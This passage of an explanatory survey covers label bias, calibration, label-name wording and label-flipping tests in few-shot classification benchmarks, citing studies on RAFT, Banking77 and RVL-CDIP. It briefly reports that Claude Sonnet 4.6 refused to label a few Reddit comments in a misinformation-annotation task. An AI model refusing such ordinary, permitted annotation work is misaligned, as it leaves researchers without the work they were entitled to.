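The average probability of "complaint" is 0.8 for the first two tweets and 0.4 for the last two, so p̄ is 0.6 for "complaint" and 0.4 for "no complaint". BiasScore is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1), or 0.1. The class accuracies are 1 and 0.5 and the overall accuracy is 0.75, so RSD is 0.25/0.75, or 0.33.

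The two measures can disagree. If the model gave every tweet a 55% probability of "complaint", BiasScore would be only 0.05. But every answer would be "complaint", so the class accuracies would be 1 and 0, and RSD would be 0.5/0.5, or 1. Reif and Schwartz recommend reporting both.

RSD works less well on unbalanced test sets because it uses overall accuracy. On the systematic-review task, a program that always answered "not included" would have an RSD of about 0.7, and one that always answered "included" would have an RSD of about 25, although both ignore the text. Replacing overall accuracy with balanced accuracy gives both programs an RSD of 1. RSD can also be high without label bias if one class is harder than another.

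### What reduced the bias and what made it worse

With no examples or only two, all the models had an RSD of at least 0.6, and the base models' RSD was near 0.9. Eight examples lowered the RSD to about 0.4, and adding more made little difference. In a balanced two-class task, an RSD of 0.4 could mean that a model gets 91% of one class right and 39% of the other.

Instruction tuning lowered RSD but often raised BiasScore. The tuned models performed better across most classes, but their average probabilities became less equal across classes. Reif and Schwartz conclude that tuning made the models more confident on some classes than on others. The remaining bias is more striking because Llama-2's chat versions had probably seen some of these tasks in training.

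Contextual calibration gave little or no improvement in these tests. On instruction-tuned models, it could lower performance, and it made label bias substantially worse. Reif and Schwartz suspect that a placeholder such as "N/A" is too unlike the inputs used to tune these models. If so, a model's response to the placeholder is weak evidence of how it responds to real texts, and the assumption behind P₀ fails.

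Other results also show calibration lowering accuracy on some tasks. *Prompt-Based Bias Calibration for Better Zero/Few-Shot Learning of Language Models* (He, Long and Roy, 2024) tested RoBERTa, an older model that fills in blanks. With examples in the prompt, correcting the model's output probabilities raised accuracy on laptop reviews from 50.8% to 65.1% but lowered it on question types from 48.3% to 42.5%. The paper's own method adjusts about 0.1% of the model's weights until neutral inputs get equal label probabilities. It scored 48.6% on question types, slightly better than no correction, but a benchmark that allowed it would no longer test an unchanged model.

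Reif and Schwartz tried two calibration methods that use more realistic inputs than "N/A". Domain-context calibration, from Fei and colleagues, uses random words from the task's texts. It helped most with few or no examples and mostly failed on instruction-tuned models with eight or more examples. Leave-one-out calibration, their own proposal, takes each example in turn as the target, removes it from the prompt and records the label probabilities. It averages these within each gold class and then over the classes, and uses the result as P₀. With 8 or 16 examples, it beat the other calibration methods on performance and on both bias measures, though RSD remained considerable.

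Leave-one-out calibration depends on having several examples of each class. RAFT's systematic-review examples appear to include only one positive, so the estimate for the positive class would come from a single prompt that contains no positives.

### How much imbalance it takes

Reif and Schwartz also varied the label balance of eight examples on 197 two-class tasks, using Llama-2 and Mistral. Going from a 4:4 split to 6:2 had little effect on bias or performance, and clear harm appeared only at 7:1 and 8:0. *Investigating the Learning Behaviour of In-context Learning* (2023) had earlier found in-context learning more robust to unbalanced labels than supervised training, whose performance dropped by up to 15%.

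These results qualify the finding by Zhao and colleagues. Zhao and colleagues' clearest evidence on label counts came from a small base model, one sentiment dataset and four examples, whereas Reif and Schwartz averaged over many tasks and included a task instruction in the prompt. But examples drawn at random from a very unbalanced dataset, such as the systematic-review task, fall within the range of imbalance that Reif and Schwartz found harmful.

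The choice of examples in the prompt affected results more than moderate label imbalance did. Llama-2-7B's base version was tested with five different sets of eight examples. Its average F1 was 0.565 with the best set for each task and 0.355 with the worst, while RSD was 0.384 and 1.083 respectively. The gap is partly due to chance because the best and worst sets were picked using the test results, but it shows that low scores and uneven class accuracy tend to occur together.

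### Evidence from newer models

Averages over many tasks can hide a strong effect on one. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, used Llama-3.1-8B to decide whether an answer to a question about a video matched the reference answer. They kept 200 answers fixed and changed only the four examples in the judge's prompt. People accepted 56.5% of these answers:

| "Yes" to "No" examples | Accepted by the model | Wrongly accepted | Wrongly rejected |
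|---|---|---|---|
| 1:3 | 58.0% | 33 | 30 |
| 2:2, first set | 55.5% | 40 | 42 |
| 2:2, second set | 55.0% | 33 | 36 |
| 3:1 | 86.0% | 66 | 7 |

Three "Yes" examples out of four raised acceptance by about 30 points, but three "No" examples didn't lower it. A second dataset showed the same pattern. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the model already leaned towards "Yes", so the "Yes" examples reinforced its bias while the "No" examples had to overcome it. They didn't record the probabilities needed to test this. The evidence for the asymmetry is also weak because they used only one set of examples at each skewed ratio, and the 3:1 set contained a different mix of question types.

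The table also shows that a balanced share of answers does not guarantee accurate labels. The first balanced set led to 82 errors, more than the 73 from the 3:1 set, but its errors in the two directions cancelled out in the acceptance rate.

The order of examples seems to matter less in some recent models. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that reordering twelve examples did not change the average margin. Attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier parts of its prompt, still favoured later examples, but other components offset this. The unchanged average suggests that order may have little effect on a benchmark score, though it may still affect the answers to particular items.

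### When the pool of examples is unbalanced

A dynamic prompt, with examples chosen separately for each target item, raises a further problem. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Imbalanced Annotations for Effective In-Context Learning*, varied the class mix of the pool from which a script selects the examples, while keeping the test set balanced. These are average accuracies on news articles and Yahoo questions, in per cent:

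| Model | Equal classes in the pool | Largest class 100 times the smallest |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 68.71 | 54.31 |
| Llama-3-70B | 86.50 | 77.60 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.45 | 76.32 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 81.91 | 75.01 |

The loss of accuracy was smaller in the stronger models but did not disappear. On the news articles, it came mainly from the rare classes. Using 16 examples instead of 8 didn't solve the problem, and neither did more elaborate ways of selecting them. Accuracy also fell when the researchers kept the number of rare-class examples constant and added examples only to the common classes, so a shortage of rare examples can't be the whole explanation.

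Correcting the imbalance by taking the same number of examples from every class lowered average accuracy on four tasks from 45.10% to 42.46%, with OPT-6.7B, eight examples and the most skewed pool. Selection by similarity works partly because the nearest examples often belong to the same class as the target. If six of the eight articles closest to a new one are about sport, the new one probably is too. An equal quota for each class replaces some of these close matches with less relevant articles.

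Calibration can discard the same information, so whether to use it depends on how skewed the pool is. On the news articles, contextual calibration lowered OPT-6.7B's accuracy from 84.45% to 78.38% with a balanced pool, but raised it from 64.02% to 74.42% with the most skewed pool.

Gao and colleagues instead multiply each candidate's similarity score by a weight for its class, and tune the weights on a balanced set of 100 labelled items. With an equal pool, this method kept nearly all of the accuracy (84.26%). With the most skewed pool, it reached 75.28%, about the same as domain-context calibration (75.58%). On an unbalanced test set, it raised macro-F1 with the most skewed pool from 45.42 to 53.85. However, it needs several labelled items from every class, so it wouldn't work with RAFT's 50 systematic-review examples.

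### Calibration when one class really is rare

Calibration assumes that a text without content should get equal probabilities for all labels. This is sensible for a balanced test set, but if only 2.8% of papers are relevant, a well-informed guess would give an unseen paper a 2.8% probability of being "included".

The conflict is clearest in batch calibration. *TriCalRAG* (2026) describes this method as estimating the bias from the average prediction over a batch of unlabelled texts, without an artificial input. If a model's probabilities on the systematic-review task were perfectly accurate, they would average 2.8% for "included". Dividing each label's probability by its average would then move the cut-off for "included" from 50% to 2.8%, so a paper with a 4% chance of being relevant would get that label.

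That cut-off maximises balanced accuracy because it gives the two classes equal weight. But it lowers ordinary accuracy and leaves the reviewer with many more irrelevant papers to read. A benchmark maker should therefore decide which errors matter before calibrating, and report the metric that fits that decision. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) uses batch calibration only to locate the bias, not as a fix for practical use.

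When labels have several tokens, calibration needs to correct the probability of the whole label, as *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes. On tasks whose labels form a scale, *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026) found that no tested correction eliminated position bias, and that settings that worked well in one case didn't always work in another.

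### Models that don't reveal their probabilities

Contextual calibration and BiasScore both require label probabilities, which OpenAI withholds for many recent models. *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes the error message for the GPT-5 series, "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models" (logprobs are the logarithms of the token probabilities). Another thread, *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, dates the restriction to the release of o1-preview. In a third, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user classifying texts got probabilities with reasoning switched off, but not when requesting the answer in a fixed machine-readable format. OpenAI's official reference, *Create chat completion*, says only that the available settings can differ between models, particularly newer reasoning models.

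One can estimate the probabilities by asking the model repeatedly and counting its answers. *RBCorr* (2026), which proposes another correction based on token probabilities, mentions this option for closed models and warns that it may be less precise. A precise estimate takes many replies. With 20 replies per item, an estimate near 50% has a margin of error of about 22 points, far too wide to tell 58% from 61.8%. Even that would require 100,000 replies for a test set of 5,000 items.

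Detecting bias is easier than correcting it, because RSD and the recall of each class can be calculated from the answers alone. For example, GPT-5.4 answers "yes" for almost all of LegalBench's contract clauses, which would give an RSD close to 1.

Someone who only needs the share of each label can correct it afterwards. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) does this with a confusion table estimated on labelled items. For two classes:

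true share = (observed share − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

Here *r* is the share of real positives that the model accepts and *f* is the share of negatives that it accepts. With Ahmad and colleagues' 3:1 prompt, *r* was 0.94 and *f* was 0.76. If the model accepted 86% of a new batch from the same source, the corrected share of positives would be about 56%. Because *r* and *f* are so close, an error of 2 points in the observed share becomes an error of 11 points in the corrected one. The correction also doesn't change the labels of individual items.

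### Choosing a remedy

The main remedies differ in cost and in what they leave uncorrected:

| Remedy | Extra cost | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Same number of examples per class | none, if enough labelled items exist | leaves recency and common-token bias |
| New random order for every target item | none | single answers still depend on the order |
| Several sets of examples | one full run per set | leaves any bias that the sets share |
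| Contextual calibration | three short runs per prompt, with access to probabilities | can increase the bias of instruction-tuned models |

For a static prompt, balanced examples in random order are a sensible default. *MMLongBench* (2025), a test of models that read images and text, arranges its examples in rounds, each with one example per label in random order. This balances the label counts and prevents one class from filling the end of the prompt. *Learning how to Forget* (2026) keeps the classes roughly balanced in prompts with many examples, including those for Banking77.

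A score from one set of examples can be unreliable even when the set is balanced. Ahmad and colleagues also ran the whole video-question system with each of five single examples in turn, and the example affected both the answers and the judging. On one dataset, the score ranged from 53.1% to 71.2% depending on the example. The score with the first example was 16.1 points higher than with none, but the average gain over all five was 5.9 points, with a standard error of 3.0, which is too uncertain to rule out no gain.

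*In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these precautions. It uses ten fixed sets of examples for each combination of task and number of examples, balances the labels whenever possible, and reports the mean and standard deviation. Another design assigns each target item to one of ten sets at random, so that the total score averages over the sets without extra prompts. Differences between sets are then harder to measure, because a test of 5,000 items leaves only 500 for each set.

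Calibration is better suited to base models and static prompts. It becomes expensive with dynamic prompts because, as *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025) points out, the bias has to be estimated again for every target item. Calibrating with three neutral inputs per item would have roughly quadrupled the $2,600 cost of running GPT-3 on RAFT. Benchmark makers who use calibration should also report the uncalibrated score.

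### Whether real users can balance their examples

Alex and colleagues drew RAFT's labelled examples at random because users can't balance texts they haven't labelled. But once users have labelled 50 random texts, they can choose which ones to put in the prompt, and RAFT's rules allow this. The semiconductor task has at least six labelled examples of each of its three classes, enough for a balanced prompt of 18.

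The choice is much narrower when a class is very rare. With one included paper among 50, a balanced prompt has only two examples. Finding four included papers by random labelling would require reading about 143 papers on average. A keyword search would be quicker, but it would probably find papers that are more alike than relevant papers generally are. A balanced prompt also doesn't show how rare the class is, so the instruction should state the expected share if the user knows it.

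When a dataset has many classes, as Banking77 does, it may be impossible to include even one example of each in the prompt. The effect of leaving classes out is uncertain. *Does an LLM Need the Citation Sentence?* (2026) tested prompts on classifying why one paper cites another, comparing three examples with six, where six were enough to cover every class. Its test sample was too small to show whether full coverage improved accuracy.

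The choice between random and balanced examples should depend on the benchmark's purpose. If it aims to predict results for someone who labels 50 texts and starts work, it should supply a random 50, preferably in several independent draws, and let entrants choose among them. If it aims to compare how well models understand a task, it should supply balanced examples, because otherwise a model can lose points for following the label counts it was shown.

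## Label names that are ambiguous or uninformative

When a prompt contains no examples or definitions, the label names are a model's only information about the classes. This is also true of many classes in RAFT's banking task, which have no example even when all 50 are in the prompt. If a name is misleading, a model can understand the text and still choose the wrong label.

### Four faults

A label name can fail in four ways:

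| Fault | Example | Likely result without further information |
|---|---|---|
| The name has no meaning | "0" and "1", or an internal code | the model guesses or follows its label bias |
| The name is broader or narrower than the class | "hate speech" for hate against immigrants or women only | the model applies the ordinary meaning |
| Two names overlap | "Transfer failed" and "Transfer not received by recipient" | the model picks either one |
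| One class mixes several kinds of item | "resume" for both CVs and business cards | the model finds the typical items and misses the others |

Numeric and coded label names usually come from how the labels were stored, such as the 3 that stands for "university" in the semiconductor dataset. They are easy to replace if a record of their meaning still exists.

In RAFT's hate-speech task, the label "hate speech" covers only hate against immigrants or women. A tweet that abuses disabled people is therefore labelled "not hate speech", even though it is hate speech in the ordinary sense. A model can apply this restriction if the prompt states it, but if the prompt lists only the two labels, a model that uses the ordinary meaning will produce false positives.

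Some similar intents in Banking77 have overlapping names. In *Automatic Labelling with Open-source LLMs using Dynamic Label Schema Integration*, Walshe, Moon and colleagues (2025) point to three about failed transfers: "Beneficiary not allowed", "Transfer failed" and "Transfer not received by recipient". If a bank blocks a payment because it doesn't allow the payee, the transfer has failed and the recipient hasn't received it, so all three names apply. Walshe and colleagues also found that some Banking77 names described their classes poorly, and had a language model write new ones.

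The mixed class in the table comes from RVL-CDIP, a collection of scanned business documents. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) reports that its "resume" class contains ordinary CVs, biographical sketches for grant applications, third-person biographies of executives, and business cards, which a reader would not expect from the name.

### The same questions under different names

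To measure the effect of wording, Beskorovainyi (2026), in *Label-Wording Augmentation in a Typed-Decision Encoder*, kept 1,000 questions the same and changed only the names of their 18 possible labels. The questions are Russian requests to a digital assistant, on topics such as the weather or alarms. The model is a small encoder with 307 million weights, which scores each label separately and writes no text. These are the accuracies of the earlier of two releases:

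| Wording of the labels | 5 options | 18 options |
|---|---|---|
| plain English key | 0.957 | 0.894 |
| ordinary Russian word | 0.956 | 0.883 |
| descriptive sentence | 0.939 | 0.848 |
| department name | 0.835 | 0.632 |
| jargon (English words in Russian spelling) | 0.633 | 0.431 |
| office slang | 0.648 | 0.428 |
| opaque code | 0.265 | 0.104 |
| random guessing | 0.200 | 0.056 |

The English keys and Russian words did better partly because the model had trained on this task with exactly those labels. The descriptive sentences are a fairer comparison with the jargon because none of them appeared in training in that form, although each shared its opening with some training label. With 18 options, the model still scored almost twice as high with the descriptive sentences as with the jargon.

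Unclear label names lower accuracy more when there are many options. Increasing the number of options from 5 to 18 lowered accuracy by 6 points with the English label names and by 20 points with the jargon ones. A benchmark maker who tests label names on a shortened list will therefore underestimate how much unclear names lower accuracy on the full list.

One bad label name can also account for much of a low score. The label for general questions was correct for 106 of the 1,000 items, but the earlier release predicted it only 7 times when it appeared under its jargon name among 18 options.

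For the later release, Beskorovainyi trained the model on several wordings of each label. Accuracy with 18 options rose to 0.640 on jargon but only to 0.146 on the codes. On the codes that didn't resemble any training label, it was 0.061, barely above chance. A large language model would probably read the jargon much better than this encoder, but no model can infer a label's meaning from a code that doesn't contain it, so the prompt has to supply a definition or examples.

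### When the name is narrower than the class

*Long Live Fine-Tuning* (Lee, Tian and colleagues, 2026) shows how errors caused by a misleading label name can look like a weakness in the model. The team collected 900 Reddit comments on three claims that fact-checkers had rated false or mostly false, including the claim that Donald Trump told Americans to drink or inject bleach against COVID-19. The three classes, "belief", "fact-check" and "other", have 300 comments each.

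The generic name for "belief" in the prompts was "spreads misinformation". With the generic names, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a macro-F1 of 0.42 and an F1 of only 0.17 on belief. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 did better, with 0.50 and 0.34. Lee and colleagues attribute Sonnet's low scores to its safety training, noting that it refused to label some comments, but it refused only 5 of 900, too few to explain the result.

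A simpler explanation may be that the prompts left out the annotators' definitions, which are broader than the generic label. For the bleach claim, "belief" includes anger, ridicule and political humour. For the claim that a billionaire couple own almost all of California's water, it includes public outrage and calls to action. Someone who jokes about Trump and bleach isn't obviously spreading misinformation, so a model that takes the generic label literally will miss many of these comments.

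Lee and colleagues also tried six narrower labels for each topic, such as "outrage" and "endorse", and converted the answers back to the three classes. With these labels, Sonnet's macro-F1 was 0.65 on the water claim, 0.52 on the bleach claim and 0.54 on a claim about gang tattoos. Its F1 on belief rose to between 0.46 and 0.72. The model and the comments were the same, so the wording of the labels must explain much of the original failure.

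This result is weaker evidence for specific labels in general because Lee and colleagues derived the new labels from the same annotated comments they used to test the models, so the improvement is probably too large. Haiku also didn't benefit overall, with a macro-F1 that averaged 0.48 over the three topics. The new labels overlap too, since the paper describes "scepticism" as a kind of "other", but its definition of "fact-check" for the water claim includes scepticism that cites credible sources.

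The best model in the study, with a score of 0.62, was the much smaller RoBERTa, which Lee and colleagues fine-tuned on labelled comments. They conclude that fine-tuning remains more reliable for this work. However, RoBERTa could learn from its training data that an angry joke counts as belief, while the other models did not have this information. A fairer comparison would have included the annotators' definitions in the prompt.

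### The RVL-CDIP audit

RVL-CDIP was released in 2015 without any such definitions to put in a prompt. It contains 400,000 scanned pages, split evenly among 16 categories such as "letter", "memo", "budget" and "invoice". The pages come from tobacco-industry documents that became public through US litigation. Who assigned the original labels is also undocumented. The dataset nevertheless became the standard test of document classification, and the best published accuracy is 98.8%.

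Larson and Leach first had to write the missing definitions. They read 1,000 training pages from each category and described what they found. Seven student volunteers then checked all 400,000 labels over about two years, while the project lead reviewed every label that they rejected or were unsure about. About 10.5% of the labels were wrong:

| Type of error | Meaning | Share of all pages |
|---|---|---|
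| unknown | the page fits none of the 16 categories | 5.17% |
| wrong | a different category fits | 3.84% |
| mixed | the page fits its own category and at least one other | 1.49% |

The error rate was 1.5% for "resume" and 31.3% for "letter". Of the 3,878 letters that received a new label, 84% became memos.

These rates depend partly on where Larson and Leach drew the boundaries. For example, scanned cheques occurred under both "budget" and "invoice". Larson and Leach assigned them all to "budget", where cheques were more common, so every cheque under "invoice" counted as an error. They also say the boundary between letters and memos is often unclear. The reviewers' agreement on a sample of 1,500 pages from five categories was 0.74 on Fleiss's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The 10.5% is therefore a good estimate of how often the labels break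 one reasonable set of rules, but other rules would give a somewhat different figure.

A system that followed these rules perfectly would match only about 90% of the original labels. To reach 98.8%, a model has to reproduce most of the labelling errors. Models can learn to do this because the errors are systematic. LayoutLMv3, a model that uses both the text and the page image, gave the original label on 75.8% of the 1,166 test pages that received a new label, and the corrected label on 15.7%.

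The audit found two further problems, one of which was duplication. In the test set, 35.2% of pages had a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training set, and the share was 82.2% for specifications. Larson and Leach counted two copies of the same form with different entries as near-duplicates, since the layout largely determines the document type. Their detection method missed about one in six of the duplicates they had found by hand, so the true share is probably higher. When they removed the duplicated pages from the test, models trained on RVL-CDIP lost 1.8 to 4.2 points, while models that classified the images without that training did about as well as before. The remaining pages were therefore no harder, and the trained models had benefited from seeing near-copies.

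The other problem was the identification codes stamped on the pages during the litigation, which appeared on 92% of a large sample. Documents with neighbouring codes are often of the same type, perhaps because companies filed them together. On handwritten pages, about 99.9% of the codes begin with a 5. A program given only features of the codes, such as their position and digits, classified 69% of the pages correctly, compared with about 6% for guessing. Erasing the codes lowered the accuracy of Donut, a published classifier, from 95.2% to 84.2%, though most other trained models lost less than 5 percentage points.

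The code on a page can reveal the recorded label even when the page's content doesn't support it. Erasing the codes lowered the trained image models' scores by 11.6 to 18.3 points on test pages whose labels were unknown, mixed or unsure, compared with 2.2 to 3.6 points on the other pages.

Larson and Leach retrained 13 models after correcting the labels and removing the duplicates and codes. The models' accuracy rose by only 0.9 to 2.9 points, because removing the duplicates and codes offset part of the gain from the corrected labels.

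### Names only, corpus definitions and dictionary definitions

Larson and Leach also gave the text of the pages to four language models, without any examples, using three prompts. The first listed only the category names. The second added definitions based on the contents of RVL-CDIP, for example that "budget" includes cheque stubs and "presentation" includes press releases. The third gave dictionary definitions of about the same length. They used the same prompts on RVL-CDIP-N, about 1,000 mostly recent documents they had collected from other sources.

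The table gives accuracy with names only, in per cent, and the change in points with each kind of definition:

| Model | RVL-CDIP: names only | Corpus | Dictionary | New documents: names only | Corpus | Dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.6 | +6.2 | +0.2 | 87.8 | +0.5 | −1.4 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 64.6 | +6.0 | +0.2 | 84.3 | −1.1 | −2.0 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 62.3 | +1.3 | −3.7 | 85.4 | −3.8 | −3.6 |
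| Mistral 7B | 57.0 | −2.4 | −1.9 | 78.2 | −1.8 | −9.9 |

The two models that gained most did so because of the information about which documents this archive files under each name. The extra length of the prompt can't be the cause, because adding dictionary definitions made no measurable difference. The same information helped little on the new documents, and it significantly lowered Qwen's accuracy there. The effects on these documents are less certain for the other models, since 1,000 pages are too few to detect a change of one or two points.

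Given only the category names, all four models scored about 20 points higher on the new documents than on RVL-CDIP. Removing the pages with wrong or uncertain labels from RVL-CDIP raised their scores by 4.6 to 5.9 points, so these labels explain roughly a quarter of the gap. The new set also covers only 12 of the 16 categories, and Larson and Leach included only unambiguous examples. Mixed categories, unclear boundaries and poor scans in RVL-CDIP probably explain much of the rest, but the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

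The corpus definitions place quotations and estimates under "invoice", but the audit rules place them under "budget". The definitions in a prompt and the rules for the gold labels can easily become inconsistent when people revise them separately.

### Whether models follow a definition

Supplying a definition doesn't guarantee that a model will use it. Mohammadi and colleagues tested this on GPT-4 and three smaller models, all now old. These are their MCC scores without and with expert definitions:

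| Model | Logical relation between two sentences | Type of well-being in mental-health posts | Hateful, offensive or normal posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.86 → 0.80 | 0.41 → 0.46 | 0.33 → 0.36 |
| LLaMA-3 | 0.47 → 0.35 | 0.29 → 0.16 | 0.14 → 0.23 |
| Phi-3 | 0.48 → 0.38 | 0.33 → 0.38 | 0.13 → 0.19 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.57 → 0.32 | 0.20 → 0.20 | 0.01 → 0.12 |

Definitions lowered every model's score on the logic task, whose labels ("entailment", "neutral" and "contradiction") are standard terms that were probably common in the models' training data. They raised every score on the hateful posts, where the line between "hatespeech" and "offensive" is a matter of convention. On a fourth dataset, about whether evidence supports a claim, scores changed by at most 0.04. Small differences in these results mean little, because GPT-4 scored 0.36, 0.42 and 0.44 on the hateful posts in three of the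 paper's experiments, all of which gave it correct definitions.

Mohammadi and colleagues then swapped the definitions, rather than the labels of the examples, so that "entailment" could be given the definition of "contradiction". A perfect classifier that followed the swapped definitions would choose the wrong names, and on three balanced classes its MCC would average −0.2 over the five possible swaps. GPT-4's score on the logic task fell only from 0.83 to 0.74, so it mostly used the usual meanings. On the mental-health posts, its score fell from 0.35 to 0.17, about halfway to the score of a model that always followed the swapped definitions. When the logic definitions were simply false, GPT-4 declined to answer.

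These results suggest that a definition works better when it sharpens the ordinary meaning of a name than when it contradicts that meaning. Beskorovainyi also cites a 2022 finding by Webson and Pavlick that prompted models were far more sensitive to the choice of label words than to the instruction. If a class differs from the ordinary meaning of its name, it is safer to change the name as well as define the class. In RAFT's hate-speech task, "hate against immigrants or women" would be a better label than "hate speech" with a restriction stated several sentences earlier.

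### A procedure for repair

A benchmark maker who has an old dataset with poor label names can proceed as follows:

1. Find the annotators' guidelines. If there are none, read labelled items from every class, leaving out the test set, and write a definition that includes the unusual kinds of item.
2. Replace codes with words, and rename classes whose names are too broad or too narrow.
3. Run a model on labelled items outside the test set, find the pairs of labels that it confuses most often, and write a rule for each pair.
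4. Try several wordings on those labelled items and choose one before running the test.
5. Have people check which test items fit several labels or none, and record every acceptable answer.
6. Publish the original names, the new names, the definitions and the scores with both versions.

Definitions have helped small models on Banking77. In *Label-Centric Knowledge Retrieval for Zero-Shot Text Classification*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested two of them on 3,080 customer queries. For their own method, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol wrote definitions and boundary rules from the label list and a task description, without seeing any queries. A search program then selected the 15 most relevant labels for each query and up to five rules for telling them apart. These are the accuracies in per cent:

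| Information in the prompt | Qwen3.5-4B | Ministral-3-3B |
|---|---|---|
| all 77 names | 68.8 | 61.2 |
| all 77 names with definitions | 73.0 | 65.9 |
| 15 selected labels with definitions | 77.1 | 67.8 |
| the same, with boundary rules | 77.5 | 73.4 |

The boundary rules added 5.7 points for Ministral but only 0.4 for Qwen, which is too little to count as an improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 86.0% when it classified the queries itself, so part of the apparent problem with the labels is the weakness of small models. A definition written only from a name also can't capture a convention that the name doesn't suggest. If the annotators had put cheques under "budget", GPT-5.6 Sol could not have inferred this from the name.

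Real errors are a better source for boundary rules. Gupta, Giri and Talur (2026), in *From Confusion to Clarity*, ran a model on labelled training items and selected the pairs of labels that accounted for at least 75% of its mistakes. They asked a language model what in the text of each misclassified item pointed to the right label, then had it combine the answers into one rule per pair. On a product catalogue with 351 categories, using Qwen3-32B, macro-F1 was 74.2 without rules, 74.8 with one general description per label, and 76.7 with a rule for each confusing pair. A rule can give the exact difference between "Women's Western Wear" and "Women's Ethnic Wear", whereas a general description of either has to distinguish it from every other category.

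People should check such rules before use. Gupta and colleagues reviewed 50 of them and on average accepted 87.3%, rejecting the rest as wrong, misleading or unhelpful. The method also needs many labelled items. The catalogue had 12,300 for training, but RAFT has only 50, too few to show which of Banking77's 2,926 pairs of labels a model confuses.

Adding a definition for every label can overload a weak model. When Walshe and colleagues put all 77 Banking77 names and descriptions into one prompt for Mistral-7B, its macro-F1 was 4.0. When they asked about one label at a time, starting with the most similar, its macro-F1 was 68.3 with descriptions and 55.6 without. Wu and colleagues' results show that newer models handle long prompts better, but a benchmark maker should still check that definitions don't lower the score.

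Comparing label wordings takes more labelled items than few-shot benchmarks usually supply. If only one of two wordings gives the right answer on a share *d* of *n* items, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about √(*d*/*n*). With *d* = 0.2 and RAFT's 50 examples, the 95% margin is about 12 points, so the comparison would detect only a very bad name. With 1,000 items, the margin is just under 3 points. A new name can also change the score through common-token bias, a model's tendency to predict words that are common in its training data, so the best wording for one model may not be the best for another.

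When an item fits several labels, the simplest rule is to accept any of them. On RVL-CDIP, this would affect about 1.5% of pages overall but 6.1% of those labelled "form". The constant-answer baseline has to be scored by the same rule, because accepting more answers makes guessing easier. If users need every label that applies, the model should list them all, and the benchmark should report precision and recall for each label.

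Items that fit no label need an option such as "none of the above", but models differ greatly in how often they use it. Larson and Leach gave models this option for 2,909 documents that belonged to none of the 16 categories. Given the corpus's category definitions, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen 3 32B chose it for about half of the documents, while Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral 7B chose it for fewer than one in ten. Larson and Leach didn't test how often models wrongly choose it for documents that do belong to a category, which a benchmark maker would also need to know.

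### Whether new labels make a new task

Rewriting the labels can change what a benchmark tests, depending on what is changed. Replacing "1" with "entailment", or adding the guidelines that the annotators used, leaves every item in its original class and brings the model's task closer to the one the annotators did. A prompt with only the original label names is further from that task, because it also tests whether the model can guess the annotators' conventions.

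The objection is stronger when whoever writes the definitions has already studied the labelled data. Larson and Leach began with 16,000 labelled pages, so a model given definitions based on that work has indirectly benefited from far more labels than any few-shot prompt contains. By the standard of Perez and colleagues, a report of the model's score should count those labels. Such definitions can also reflect one archive's conventions, as Qwen's lower accuracy on the new documents suggests. They suit a benchmark meant to predict how well a model will apply that archive's filing scheme. General definitions and unambiguous items are better for testing whether a model can recognise an invoice from any source.

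Changing the gold labels or merging two classes creates a new task and can change which system scores higher. Under RVL-CDIP's original labels, LayoutLMv3 scored 94.8% and a much simpler linear classifier scored 93.1%. When Larson and Leach scored the same predictions against corrected labels, leaving out pages with no clear answer, LayoutLMv3 scored 94.6% and the linear classifier 94.8%. A corrected benchmark therefore needs its own version number. Running several models on both versions lets readers see how far the old scores still apply.

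## What the examples teach and what the model already knew

A model may get a high few-shot score because it worked out the rule from the examples, or because it had already learned the task in training and the prompt only had to indicate which task to do. An ordinary benchmark can't distinguish these explanations because the examples and the model's earlier knowledge lead to the same answers. The difference may not matter to someone who wants to find complaints among tweets, but a company with its own definition of a complaint needs a model that can pick up a new rule, and a high score on a familiar task is weak evidence that a model can do this.

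Researchers have tried to separate the two explanations by changing the labels on the examples. Suppose a model scores 90% on a task with two equally common classes. These are the scores to expect in the two extreme cases:

| Labels on the examples | The model only recognises the task | The model only follows the examples |
|---|---|---|
| correct | 90% | 90% |
| random | 90% | 50% |
| flipped, so that "positive" means negative | 90% | 10% |
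| meaningless names, such as "foo" and "bar" | 50% | 90% |
| the same label on every example | 90% | 50% |

In the fourth row, the correct answers are also "foo" and "bar", so a model that ignores the examples has no way to match each word to its class. In the other rows, the gold labels are unchanged.

### Random labels

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) replaced the correct label on every example with one drawn at random from the label set. They tested six models with 774 million to 175 billion weights on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, with 16 examples per prompt. Random labels lowered the average score by only 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 points in multiple choice. In a smaller test with two of the models, examples with only wrong labels still worked better than no examples, although one of them, GPT-J, scored nearly 10%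 lower in classification than it did with correct labels.

Other changes to the examples hurt performance more. Replacing the texts with unrelated sentences lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the model had to predict a label from a text. Min and colleagues conclude that examples help mainly by showing the allowed answers, the kind of text to expect and the format.

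Two facts help explain why random labels have little effect. With two classes, half of the random labels are still correct. Three of the models, when scored in the usual way, also did no better than guessing on many of the datasets even with correct labels, so wrong labels could hardly make them worse. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) accounts for both by flipping the labels instead of randomising them and marking the cases where a model does no better than guessing with the normal labels. In the remaining cases, flipping usually lowered the accuracy of Llama and Falcon models significantly.

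### Flipped and meaningless labels across model sizes

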